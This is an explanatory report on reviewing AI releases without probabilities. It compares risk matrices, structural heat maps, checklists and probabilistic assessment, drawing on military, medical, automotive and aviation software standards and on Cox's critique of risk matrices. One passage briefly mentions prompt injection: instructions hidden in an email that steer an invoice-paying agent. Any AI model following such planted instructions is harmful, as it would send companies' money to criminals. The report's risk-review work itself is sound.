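# Reviewing AI Releases Without Probabilities: Structural Heat Maps, Checklists and Their Alternatives

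## What a release review decides and how risk can be described

A release review is the assessment an AI developer makes before giving a model or product to users, to decide whether to release, restrict, delay or cancel it. A post-incident assessment raises similar questions after an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, and aims to find what failed and what must change. In both, a small group with a deadline has to choose the few problems that deserve serious study from a very long list of things that could go wrong.

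The list is long because a general-purpose model can do so much. It might help a stranger write malware, give a patient bad advice or delete a company's files. There are also many systems to review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions through other software. No risk department can run a full engineering study on every agent.

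A new model also has no failure record, whereas an engineer reviewing a pressure valve can look up how often valves of that kind have stuck. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that, for the most capable general-purpose systems, many safeguards lack sustained evidence from real use, and many harms emerge only after other firms have built the model into their products. Testing before release fills part of the gap, but capability tests measure what a model can do, not how often it will do harm. And testers who find nothing have not shown that the risk is low, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts.

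### From hazard to decision

*Risk management* (2021), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, and places risk treatment after the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues add a planning step before the assessment, in which the organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

Identification means finding and describing what could go wrong. The basic unit is the hazard, which ISO defines as a "source of potential harm". If an agent has the password to a company's bank account, that access is a hazard even if the agent never misuses it. The same model in a plain chat window, with no access to any account, does not carry this hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses how developers argue for safety, explains that safety engineers always begin by scoping the system and its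 context because hazards depend on the setting.

In the analysis step, reviewers work out how serious each risk is. Severity is the amount of harm if the event happens. A customer-service model that leaks one address does less damage than one that leaks the whole customer file. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens. ISO deliberately defines it broadly, so that both a subjective judgement in words and a measured frequency count. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a manual from the US standards institute, has a stricter definition that ties likelihood to a stated period and splits it into two parts. For an agent that pays bills, a reviewer would estimate the chance that someone sends it a forged invoice in the next six months, and then the chance that the forgery leads to a loss.

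Evaluation compares the result with the criteria the organisation set at the start. AI developers mostly do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safeguards or block release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a typical example: roughly, if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons, the developer adds security, access controls and live monitoring. A risk tier is a class of risk to which a company has tied particular safeguards or decisions in advance. In the version of Meta's framework that the Report tabulates, "moderate" means release with suitable safeguards, "high" means do not release, and "critical" means stop development. These frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power, so to that extent the industry already decides without probabilities.

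Treatment means reducing a risk, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. If a filter blocks most requests for malicious code, the requests that still get through are the residual risk of malware misuse. A developer has to keep residual risk under its risk tolerance, which the glossary of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines as the maximum level of risk an organisation is willing to accept. Some developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for an internal coding agent might argue that the agent cannot send source code outside the company because it has no network connection, and support this with logs of attempts to send code out during testing.

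A team decides on release during evaluation, usually more than once, because it has to analyse the risk again after adding each new safeguard. If the residual risk is still too high, Ziosi and colleagues write, the developer should add more safeguards, halt the deployment or, if the model is already out, recall it. A company can also restrict a release without blocking it entirely. Crossing a lower threshold may lead it to admit only verified users, while crossing a higher one may rule out any public release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was withheld from public release because of cybersecurity concerns.

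There is no settled way for a team to combine its findings. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers' frameworks judge risks one at a time, and that there is no agreement on whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Anyone using a coloured table therefore has to decide what one red cell among many green ones means.

### Words, scores and quantities

A reviewer can express a risk in words, in scores or in real quantities, and NIST has a name for each.

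A qualitative assessment uses levels such as low, moderate and high, which decision makers understand quickly. Because there are few levels, many risks end up with the same label. Experts with different backgrounds can also give quite different ratings unless the organisation defines each level clearly. NIST's suggestion to write the reason next to each rating is a small but useful remedy.

Levels of this sort form an ordinal scale, which ranks them without measuring the distances between them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, uses such a scale for autonomy. At level 0 a system only answers prompts. At level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment. A level 4 system is more autonomous than a level 2 system, but that does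 not make it twice as autonomous, and the step from 0 to 1 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

A semi-quantitative assessment puts numbers on the levels, but the numbers keep their meaning only inside the scheme. On a scale of 100, in NIST's example, the difference between 70 and 71 is negligible and the difference between 36 and 70 is worth noticing. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for companies that run many agents, has a score of this kind:

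R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Here, I is impact (up to 10), A is autonomy (up to 5) and T is a score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. The maximum total is 38. An agent with the highest impact and autonomy gets at least 30, which is above the top tier's cut-off of 28.5 whatever tools it has. A read-only agent with 60 harmless tools gets 9.2, which puts it in the bottom tier. The designers chose the weights, and a score of 9.2 means nothing under a different formula.

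In a quantitative assessment, numbers keep their proportions in every context, so a 2% chance of a loss is always twice a 1% chance. This lets reviewers weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes this approach for AI misuse. Its method breaks each risk into representative scenarios, separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would occur anyway, and sets the limit in terms of expected harm. Such assessments take expert time, and NIST warns that they lose rigour when subjective guesses are hidden in the figures.

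Authorities differ slightly in how they use "semi-quantitative" and "quantitative". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance for military projects, classes "likely to occur once per year on one site" as semi-quantitative and a band between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year as quantitative. The second usage would match NIST's, but the first probably would not.

### One payment agent, four tools

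Arguments over how to review AI systems often involve four tools. A risk matrix is a table that crosses likelihood with severity and gives each cell a priority, usually shown as a colour. A structural heat map is also a coloured table, but its axes are features of the system and its setting, such as autonomy or reversibility, and it has no axis for likelihood. A checklist is a fixed list of items that someone must confirm before work proceeds. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models the chains of events that lead to harm and calculates how likely each chain is.

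Suppose a company is about to release an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them by bank transfer. The hazard is the agent's authority to send money. The entries below are invented, but each follows the format of the tool it illustrates.

| Tool | What the reviewer writes down | What the reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | "Agent pays a forged invoice for $50,000": likelihood 3 (possible), consequence 4 (major), score 12 | How often such a payment will happen |
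| Structural heat map | Authority to complete transactions: red. Payments irreversible: red. A person can step in while the agent works: amber | What the agent can do and how the company has set it up |
| Checklist | Payment cap enforced in software: yes. Approver sees the payee's name: yes. Bank credentials expire: no, so the release waits | Whether each control exists and works |
| PRA | Forged invoices per year; chance the agent accepts one; chance the approver misses it; chance the bank cannot recover the money | A number, with its uncertainty, for every link in the chain |

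The matrix entry uses the five-by-five grid in *Risk matrix*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), which multiplies a likelihood rating by a consequence rating. The forged payment scores 8 if it is rated "unlikely", 16 if "likely" and 20 if "almost certain", which the agency classes as extreme. For a new agent with no payment history, there is very little evidence to support any of these ratings. The UK Ministry of Defence lists three sources for a likelihood: experts who know similar systems, historical data, and detailed modelling. The first two are limited here, and the third would take most of the work of a PRA.

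A heat map also lets a reviewer rate a hazard directly. The Ministry notes that a matrix, strictly speaking, applies to accidents, since a hazard has only the potential for harm. A reviewer using a matrix must therefore first invent a specific accident and assign it a sum of money.

The heat map entries adapt rows from the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), where a single "high" is enough to put an agent in the top tier. With this structural approach, a reviewer asks how the agent actually runs instead of guessing at frequency. Most of the answers are facts about permissions and settings that the reviewer can look up, but some take investigation. Hsu and colleagues readily class "move funds" as irreversible, but they want to see the approval log before classifying autonomy. If the people who approve payments click "yes" by reflex, the agent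 is more autonomous than its settings suggest, and they would classify it that way.

Unlike the coloured tables, the checklist can stop the release by itself. Hsu and colleagues call pass-or-fail conditions of this type floors, and a failed safety floor blocks their reliability certificate even when the agent's average performance is high. A checklist cannot rank two hazards whose controls are all in place, and it does not protect against a harm that nobody thought to list.

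PRA needs the most data, but it can still help with a new agent because it breaks the accident into links, some of which a team can measure. The company can send the agent a thousand forged invoices in a test environment and count how many it pays. It can test the human approvers the same way. The number of forgeries that criminals will send next year still has to be estimated, but everyone can see which part of the analysis depends on judgement.

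### Estimating a risk and deciding where to look

People use coloured tables to estimate how large a risk is and compare it with what the organisation will tolerate, or to decide where to look first. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends its matrices for a "coarse sift" early in a project, to focus attention on the most significant issues, and again after incidents, to gauge how much a new concern matters. It regards them as good for comparing issues within one system but ineffective for understanding absolute risk. For complex or high-consequence issues, it does not want the matrix to be the only technique.

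A structural heat map alone can do only the sifting. A red cell for reversibility means that a mistake cannot be undone, but the table does not show how often the mistake will occur.

Sifting can also go wrong, and an item ranked last may never get a second look. *Spatial Action Review* (2026) gives an example from microscopy. An AI system answered questions about images of cells and then had to point to the right spot. In 148 cases, 27.4% of the run, it answered correctly but pointed to the wrong place. A coloured map showed the share of these silent failures for each type of question. Questions about whether a structure was present had the worst colour, with shares from 47.1% to 73.7%, but there were only 42 of them. Questions about location had lower shares, from 24.1% to 32.9%, but accounted for 101 of the 148 failures. A supervisor who wanted to remove as many failures as possible would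 have started in the wrong place by going on colour alone. The map therefore shows the counts beside the colours.

AI companies use risk ratings both to sift models for review and to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under NVIDIA's framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, a model with a risk score of 4 goes to a business unit leader for approval, and one with a score of 5 goes to an independent committee. This is sifting, because the score determines who reviews the model and the reviewers can still disagree with it. Meta's "high" tier comes with the rule "do not release", so the rating determines the outcome. If a company attaches such a rule to a red cell in a heat map, the cell no longer just shows where attention is needed but also determines which risks are acceptable, even if nobody intended it to.

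Evidence about one job therefore transfers poorly to the other. A proof that a colour scheme can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one is a direct objection to reading the colours as sizes. It matters less to a team that uses the colours only to order its week's work, provided someone still gets to the larger loss in time. If reviewers in an experiment spot more faults with a coloured table, that supports using the table to sift, but it doesn't show whether a red cell is a good enough reason to cancel a release.

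## How a heat map without probabilities is built

Weapons engineers faced a lack of failure records long before AI developers did. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, uses an ordinary risk matrix for hardware. But military software usually serves a single application, so engineers have no similar items whose failures they could count. The Department concluded that the chance of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. Its table for software therefore crosses severity with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

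### Severity and control in the military standard

The severity axis has four classes. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, do significant irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical accident could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cause lost working days or cost at least $100,000, and negligible accidents cause less harm than that.

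The control axis has five categories. They differ mainly in whether anyone or anything can step in when the software goes wrong.

1. **Autonomous:** the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a fault and intervene in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to act. Displays that an operator must obey at once to avoid an accident also belong here.
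3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and there are several independent backups for each dangerous condition.
4. **Influential:** the software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information.

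Each combination of severity and control has an index from 1 to 5, and a lower index means more work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 4 the team must run tests aimed specifically at safety. At index 3 those tests must be in depth, and the team must also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. Software at index 5 needs no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that it belongs there.

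Suppose a program opens and closes a pressure valve faster than any operator could react, and a wrong move could kill someone. The function is autonomous and the harm catastrophic, so the index is 1. Adding a mechanical relief valve that has time to act makes the function semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1. It becomes 2 only when someone or something else has to complete each command and there are several independent backups. If the worst outcome were critical rather than catastrophic, the relief valve alone would change the index from 1 to 2, and the team could skip the code analysis.

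Each cell in this table is a separate decision about how much work a combination deserves, so adding the row and column numbers would not reproduce the table. The numbers add up to 4 both for an autonomous function with marginal consequences and for a redundant one with catastrophic consequences, but the first has index 3 and the second has index 2.

Under the Department's rules, a team also cannot make a function look safer by not examining it. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the software's contribution to risk is recorded as high, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or formally ask someone to accept a high risk. Incomplete tasks are recorded as a serious risk for index 2, a medium risk for index 3 and a low risk for index 4.

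Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, complained that programmes often stop after assigning the index, labelling the matching requirements "safety" and testing them, which is at best the work for index 3. In one of Whitford's examples of what this can miss, a low-priority process checks that a weapon is not in shutdown. Before it can act on the result, a high-priority process detects a critical fault and shuts the weapon down. The first process then resumes where it left off and starts fuzing the weapon. A test would reveal this only if the interruption happened to fall between the check and the action, but an analyst can see the flaw by reading the code. Moving the check inside the lock that protects the weapon's state fixes it.

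Engineers return to likelihood once this work is finished. The Department of Defense warns that its software table resembles a risk matrix but is not an assessment of risk. Engineers use the index to decide how closely to examine the software, then use their findings in an assessment of the whole system, which still includes severity and probability. For defects that remain in the software, an appendix offers a rule of thumb based on counting interlocks, devices that block a dangerous action. If a defect leaves no working independent interlock before a catastrophic or critical accident, the risk is high. The risk is serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain, and low if three remain.

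The US Department of the Air Force (2026) follows the same order in a safety supplement for its Arnold test complex. Engineers there use an adapted version of the software table, but every hazard analysis must also state a severity and a probability. The supplement puts the chance of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1, so engineers who rely on a person as a main protection may not rate an accident as less likely than level C, which the military standard calls "occasional".

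A speaker at the NDIA, a defence industry association, pointed out that the standard had no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) described an Army safety office's work on adapting the criteria for severity, control and rigour to AI. The office's scale of automation ranks AI decisions that nobody can override highest, followed by decisions that a person can override. Mutuel expected requests to field systems up to the overridable level. The distinction suits AI agents because the same language model may be only influential when it advises a clerk and autonomous once someone connects it to a bank account.

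### Medical devices, cars and aircraft

Three civilian standards also avoid estimating how often software will fail, but each lets likelihood back in at a different point.

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the standard IEC 62304, sorts software systems by the worst harm they could contribute to. Class C covers death or serious injury, and class B covers lesser injuries. Class A covers software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or whose risk is acceptable given controls outside the software. The class determines which development tasks are required. According to the Johner Institute, a manufacturer that skips the classification must treat all its software as class C.

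External controls can be hardware, independent software or a hospital procedure. A manufacturer can add one and then reclassify the software, much as a relief valve changes the control category of a valve program. But the boundary of class A still depends on likelihood, because someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is "unacceptable", and the IEC defines risk estimation as assigning values to both the probability and the severity of harm. Medical Device HQ, a training firm, says many developers wrongly believe that they must set the probability of harm at 100% for software. The firm divides that probability into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that the situation then causes harm.

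A second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour. The higher level would cover the current classes B and C. The second edition was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

For cars, engineers using ISO 26262 assume that a malfunction happens and then rate three things: how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and whether the driver or others could avoid the harm. The second rating, called exposure, is explicitly a likelihood, with classes from very low to high probability. A steering fault at motorway speed would typically get the highest integrity level, D, because it can kill, cars spend a lot of time on motorways, and drivers can do little about it. Each step down in exposure would lower that level by one. The likelihood of the software fault itself does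 not affect the rating. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard on military vehicles, because MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk.

DO-178C assigns aircraft software one of five levels, based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives that the developer must meet. Level D has 26, and level E, for failures with no effect on safety, has none. A level is not a failure rate, and engineers may not convert it into one. The aircraft's separate safety assessment covers probability, and the usual target for a catastrophic failure is below one in a billion per flight hour.

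In all four industries, the table without software failure rates is part of a larger safety process that considers likelihood, so an AI developer who copies the table alone gets only a screening tool.

### A heat map for an email-and-payments agent

The following heat map is an invented example, made for illustration. No company uses it and nobody has tested it.

The agent reads a company's shared inbox, answers suppliers, updates their bank details and pays their invoices. Each of these functions gets its own row, because one rating for the whole agent would hide the difference between reading email and paying invoices. The six columns use marks from 0 to 3, where 3 is the worst.

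| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Agent suggests, a person acts | A person approves each action | Agent acts alone, a person has time to stop it | Agent acts alone, too fast for anyone to stop it | Settings and the approval log |
| Authority | Public or test data only | Reads or files private data | Writes to outsiders in the company's name | Moves money or decides where it goes | List of live permissions |
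| Reversibility | One click restores everything | Staff can repair it within a day | An outsider has to agree to undo it | No dependable way back | Record of a rehearsed undo |
| Detectability | An alarm sounds before any effect | Staff notice the same day | The monthly check finds it | Only an outsider's complaint reveals it | Planted errors, with the time until someone noticed |
| Scale of exposure | Own staff only | One supplier, or $1,000 a day | 100 suppliers, or $50,000 a day | More, or no enforced limit | An attempt to exceed the limit |
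| Dependence on a single safeguard | Three or more independent safeguards | Two | One | None | Planted errors, with each safeguard switched off in turn |

The autonomy column is related to the military control categories, and the last column uses the military count of interlocks. "Scale of exposure" means how far one day's errors could reach. In the car standard, exposure means how often a situation occurs, so a team should write down which meaning it intends.

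If evidence is missing, the mark is 3. Without this rule, a team that had never practised reversing a payment could call its payments reversible because the bank's website mentions recalling transfers.

Three rules turn the marks into actions:

1. **Named owner.** If authority is at least 2 and the row contains any 3, one named person must accept the row in writing.
2. **Extra test.** If authority and detectability are both at least 2, the team plants errors in the function before release and measures how many get through.
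3. **Release block.** If authority and reversibility are both 3 and the safeguard mark is at least 2, the function stays switched off. The rest of the agent can still go out.

The first four rows below show the agent as its developers originally built it. The fifth shows payments after the company added human confirmation.

| Function | Autonomy | Authority | Reversibility | Detectability | Scale | Single safeguard | Action |
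|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming mail | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | None |
| Send replies | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Owner, extra test |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Owner, extra test, block |
| Pay invoices | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Owner, extra test, block |
| Pay invoices, with confirmation | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Owner, extra test |

Sorting mail has two marks of 3 and triggers nothing. The agent sorts alone and without safeguards, but at worst it misfiles a message, which staff can move back.

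The marks for sending replies and for paying invoices both add up to 15, but only paying invoices meets the conditions for a block. It combines authority over money, payments that can't be reversed, and only one safeguard, a program that matches each invoice to a purchase order. A total would hide this difference, and there are also mathematical objections to adding ordinal marks.

Reviewers have to score a function's later effects as well as its direct ones. Changing bank details, for example, should score above 0 for reversibility. Anyone can type the old account number back in, but the company cannot count on recovering a payment that has already gone to the new account.

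When the company requires a person to confirm each payment, autonomy falls from 3 to 1, and the safeguard mark falls from 2 to 1 because there are now two checks. This lifts the block. The agent can still move money and the transfers are still irreversible, so authority and reversibility stay at 3. Detectability stays at 2 because any wrong payments the person confirms still go unnoticed until the monthly check. Scale stays at 2 unless the company also lowers the payment cap.

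The team needs evidence to justify the lower marks. If the approver sees only the agent's summary of an invoice, a forgery that fools the agent will probably fool the approver too, so the two checks are not independent. The approver should see the original invoice and the supplier's known account number. The team could then mix 50 forged invoices in with the real ones and require the approver to stop at least 45. If the approver stops only 20, or is logged approving invoices every two seconds, the safeguard mark and the block both return to 2. A second approver looking at the same screen would not count as another safeguard, because the same forgery could mislead both people.

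That test adds a measured rate to a heat map that was supposed to do without probabilities. A rate is reasonable here because the team can get it by counting.

Confirming payments does not address the risk in the bank details row. A criminal who persuades the agent to change a supplier's account can wait for a genuine invoice, and the approver will see a familiar supplier and a correct amount. The company could phone each supplier on a number it already has and hold payments to new accounts for a week. It could also take account changes away from the agent and leave them to staff, which would remove the row. The Department of Defense tells designers to eliminate a hazard if they can, and to turn to procedures and training only after design changes, engineered devices and warnings. Human confirmation is mostly a procedure, so the company should consider other remedies first.

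This map misses risks that pass from one row to another. A criminal can hide instructions to the agent in an email, which arrives through the sorting function, and that function triggers no action. A careful team would add a row for outside text that reaches the payment function. Setting a cut-off, such as requiring two safeguards instead of three, is also a decision about how much risk the company will accept, and someone with the authority to make that decision should sign it.

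### A security assessment that a computer can check

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) built a more elaborate system of this type in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, with rules that a computer can execute and check. The system rates how feasible an attack would be given the defences a project can show it has, without estimating how often anyone will attempt it.

An assessor first scores security controls from 0 to 3, where 3 is best. For example, for limits on how fast users can send requests, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts. The assessor may look only in specified files, and a control with no evidence in them scores 0.

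The program then combines controls into mitigations, the defences listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation, while others can stand in for one another:

strength of a mitigation = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute control)

If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the substitutes score 0 and 2, the mitigation has strength 1, because no other control can make up for a weak mandatory one. The substitute that scores 0 doesn't lower the result, because a good substitute makes up for a bad one.

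Finally, the program rates each attack technique. Huang and colleagues divide its mitigations into core ones, which block the main mechanism of the attack, and optional ones, which add further protection. The program works down this list and stops at the first line that fits:

- Feasibility 3: at least one core mitigation has strength 0.
- Feasibility 2: at least one core mitigation has strength 1, or at least one optional mitigation has strength 0.
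- Feasibility 1: at least one core mitigation has strength 2, or at least one optional mitigation has strength 1.
- Feasibility 0: every core mitigation has strength 3, and every optional one has at least strength 2.

The system's owner separately rates the impact of each attack from 0 to 3.

The researchers proved four properties of these rules. Every result stays on the scale from 0 to 3 (boundedness), and every possible set of scores produces a rating (totality). The program always picks the highest level whose conditions hold (ordered consistency), and strengthening a control can never make an attack look more feasible (monotonicity). For the proof, they used a solver to search for counterexamples across all the scores the rules allow. It ran 302 checks and found none.

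A rating system that isn't monotonic can reward bad behaviour. If a rule required an extra test only when a log contained errors, a team could avoid the test by switching off the log. The three rules for the payment agent are monotonic too, since each applies only when marks are high enough, and lowering a mark can never trigger one.

These proofs are about the rules, not the outside world. For example, a program that rated every attack 3, whatever the defences, would also be bounded, total, consistent and monotonic.

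#### The trial on five projects

Huang and colleagues tried the system on specific versions of five open-source projects: three tools for running AI models (KServe, vLLM and TorchServe), a library of vision models (Ultralytics), and a small demonstration that classifies cassava leaves. The full scheme has 62 controls, but public code can provide evidence for only some of them, so the trial used 15. It covered 54 attack techniques, all with an impact of 2.

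They then hypothetically raised up to eight controls per project to the top score and ran the program again. The controls included fixed versions for dependencies, vulnerability scanning, a list of software components and incident response plans. The summary index in the table below is the sum of each attack's feasibility multiplied by its impact, with a maximum of 324.

| Project | Summary index | Attacks with feasibility 3 | Attacks with feasibility 0 | Worst-case rating |
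|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 → 184 | 19 → 19 | 2 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| vLLM | 232 → 210 | 25 → 25 | 0 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| Ultralytics | 298 → 256 | 42 → 38 | 0 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| TorchServe | 268 → 230 | 30 → 25 | 0 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| Cassava example | 324 → 266 | 54 → 43 | 0 → 9 | 6 → 6 |

The index fell by 7% to 18%. Since it adds up ordinal marks, the researchers treat it as a rough summary and give more weight to the counts. In KServe, for instance, the whole improvement came from seven attacks whose feasibility rating fell from 1 to 0, while the 28 attacks rated 2 or 3 kept their ratings.

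The worst-case rating is the highest product of feasibility and impact for any attack, here 3 × 2 = 6. It falls only if no attack remains at feasibility 3, and one core mitigation with strength 0 is enough to keep an attack there. The paper improvements did not touch access control, request limits, abuse detection or threat modelling. Threat modelling scored 0 in all five projects, and abuse detection scored 0 in the four where it applied. Even in the cassava example, 11 attacks left the top level but 43 remained. A better list of software components does not make up for a missing defence against a different attack. This is a good argument for showing the worst case next to any total in release reviews, because a team can improve the total substantially without addressing its most serious weaknesses.

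The researchers also added an automatic list of software components and a security scan to copies of two projects, KServe and vLLM, then scored the new files. In each project, one attack moved from feasibility 1 to 0. The effect is small, but it shows that the ratings respond to actual engineering work as well as to edited scores.

Another experiment varied the rules for combining controls. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all 54 attacks in all five projects received feasibility 3, both before and after the improvements. When they let any control substitute for any other, the index fell by 10% to 23%. They suggest trying the rules on a few representative projects first, and suspecting that the rules are too strict if, in most of those projects, more than about 90% of attacks land in the top level. The same check would help with the payment agent, because nobody could use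 the map to decide what to fix first if the rules blocked every function of every agent a company built.

#### What the trial leaves untested

The results depend heavily on what a public code repository contains. If a company has an excellent incident team but its records never appear there, the system would score that control 0. Because the trial fixed impact at 2, it did not test how well owners judge consequences. Two assessors gave the same score to 18 of 30 controls. Seven of their 12 disagreements were about whether a control deserved a 0 or something higher, which can determine whether an attack is placed in the top level.

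Most importantly, nobody has compared the ratings with incidents. One could score many projects as they were several years ago, then check whether those with more attacks at feasibility 3 later suffered more successful attacks. Five projects scored at a single point in time are not enough to test this.

The trial also didn't include anyone making a decision. A suitable experiment would give some reviewers the ratings and others only the underlying files, ask both groups which weaknesses to fix before release, and then have security specialists attack the resulting systems. A reviewer who sees a 3 currently knows that the files lack evidence of at least one core defence against that attack, but nobody yet knows how much more often such attacks succeed.

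## What mathematics shows about coloured risk tables

Arithmetic can reveal some faults in coloured tables without any incident data. Most of the known results concern ordinary risk matrices and go back to the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) measured the size of a risk by its expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by severity, and examined how well a matrix's colours agree with that number. Only some of the results apply to a table that has no likelihood axis.

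### Colours and expected loss

Cox uses the term "range compression" for putting very different risks under one colour. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarises a study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, gives an example from the oil industry. The top severity class in the example starts at $20 million and also includes a loss of $50 billion, roughly the size of BP's after the Macondo blowout.

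Colours can also reverse the true order of risks. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as high. A hazard that is high on both is a high risk, a hazard that is high on only one is a medium risk, and the rest are low risks. Suppose also that more severe hazards are rarer, so that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. Then no hazard can be high on both.

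| Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | Between 0.25 and 0.5 | Low | Above 0.125, up to 0.141 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | Medium | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Medium | 0 to 0.125 |

The product of likelihood and severity is largest when both are 0.375 and shrinks as they move apart, so every risk in the low cell is larger than every risk in the medium cells. For example, a hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low and has an expected loss of 0.14, while one with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is rated medium and has an expected loss of 0.035. A team that followed the ratings would start with the second hazard, although the first has four times the expected loss.

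Cox calls this "worse than useless" because tossing a coin would work better. If the likelihoods are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75, a third of the hazards fall in the low cell. Two hazards picked at random then have different ratings in four cases out of nine, and the ratings put them in the wrong order every time. In the other five cases the ratings match and the team has to guess. The team is therefore right about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin.

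Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the effect in real data. They argue that severe events are normally rare and mild ones common, because people have worked hardest to prevent the worst events. Among 12 infections that a blood transfusion could pass on in Canada, they found a strong negative correlation between severity and frequency (−0.81). There was range compression, since the green class held risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the colours put the real infections in the right order. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added invented infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, came out yellow, while a real virus with a risk of 3 stayed green. The severity figures were the researchers' own judgements, so the "true" order is partly opinion.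 The case suggests that the worst result is possible in practice but not routine.

Open-ended classes can also cause reversals. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), which lists 24 faults, repeats Cox's example, which uses an older version of the US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency class, so the ten-pound spill is rated higher because it is more severe. Yet the one-ounce leak spills 52.5 pounds over a week, more than five times as much as the other.

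With AI systems, the likelihood also depends on how reviewers define the event, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million. The likelihood per conversation is at the bottom of any scale. But if the chatbot has ten million conversations a year, this will happen about ten times, so it is almost certain to happen at least once that year. Both descriptions are correct, so reviewers can place the same fault at either end of the likelihood axis.

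### Which colourings are consistent

Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix so that it agrees with expected loss as far as possible. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that goes through the proofs, sets out three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a line that rises from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of some other colour, so a tiny increase in likelihood and severity cannot turn green into red.
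- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can fully manage this, so Cox requires it only for red and green and lets the middle colours overlap.

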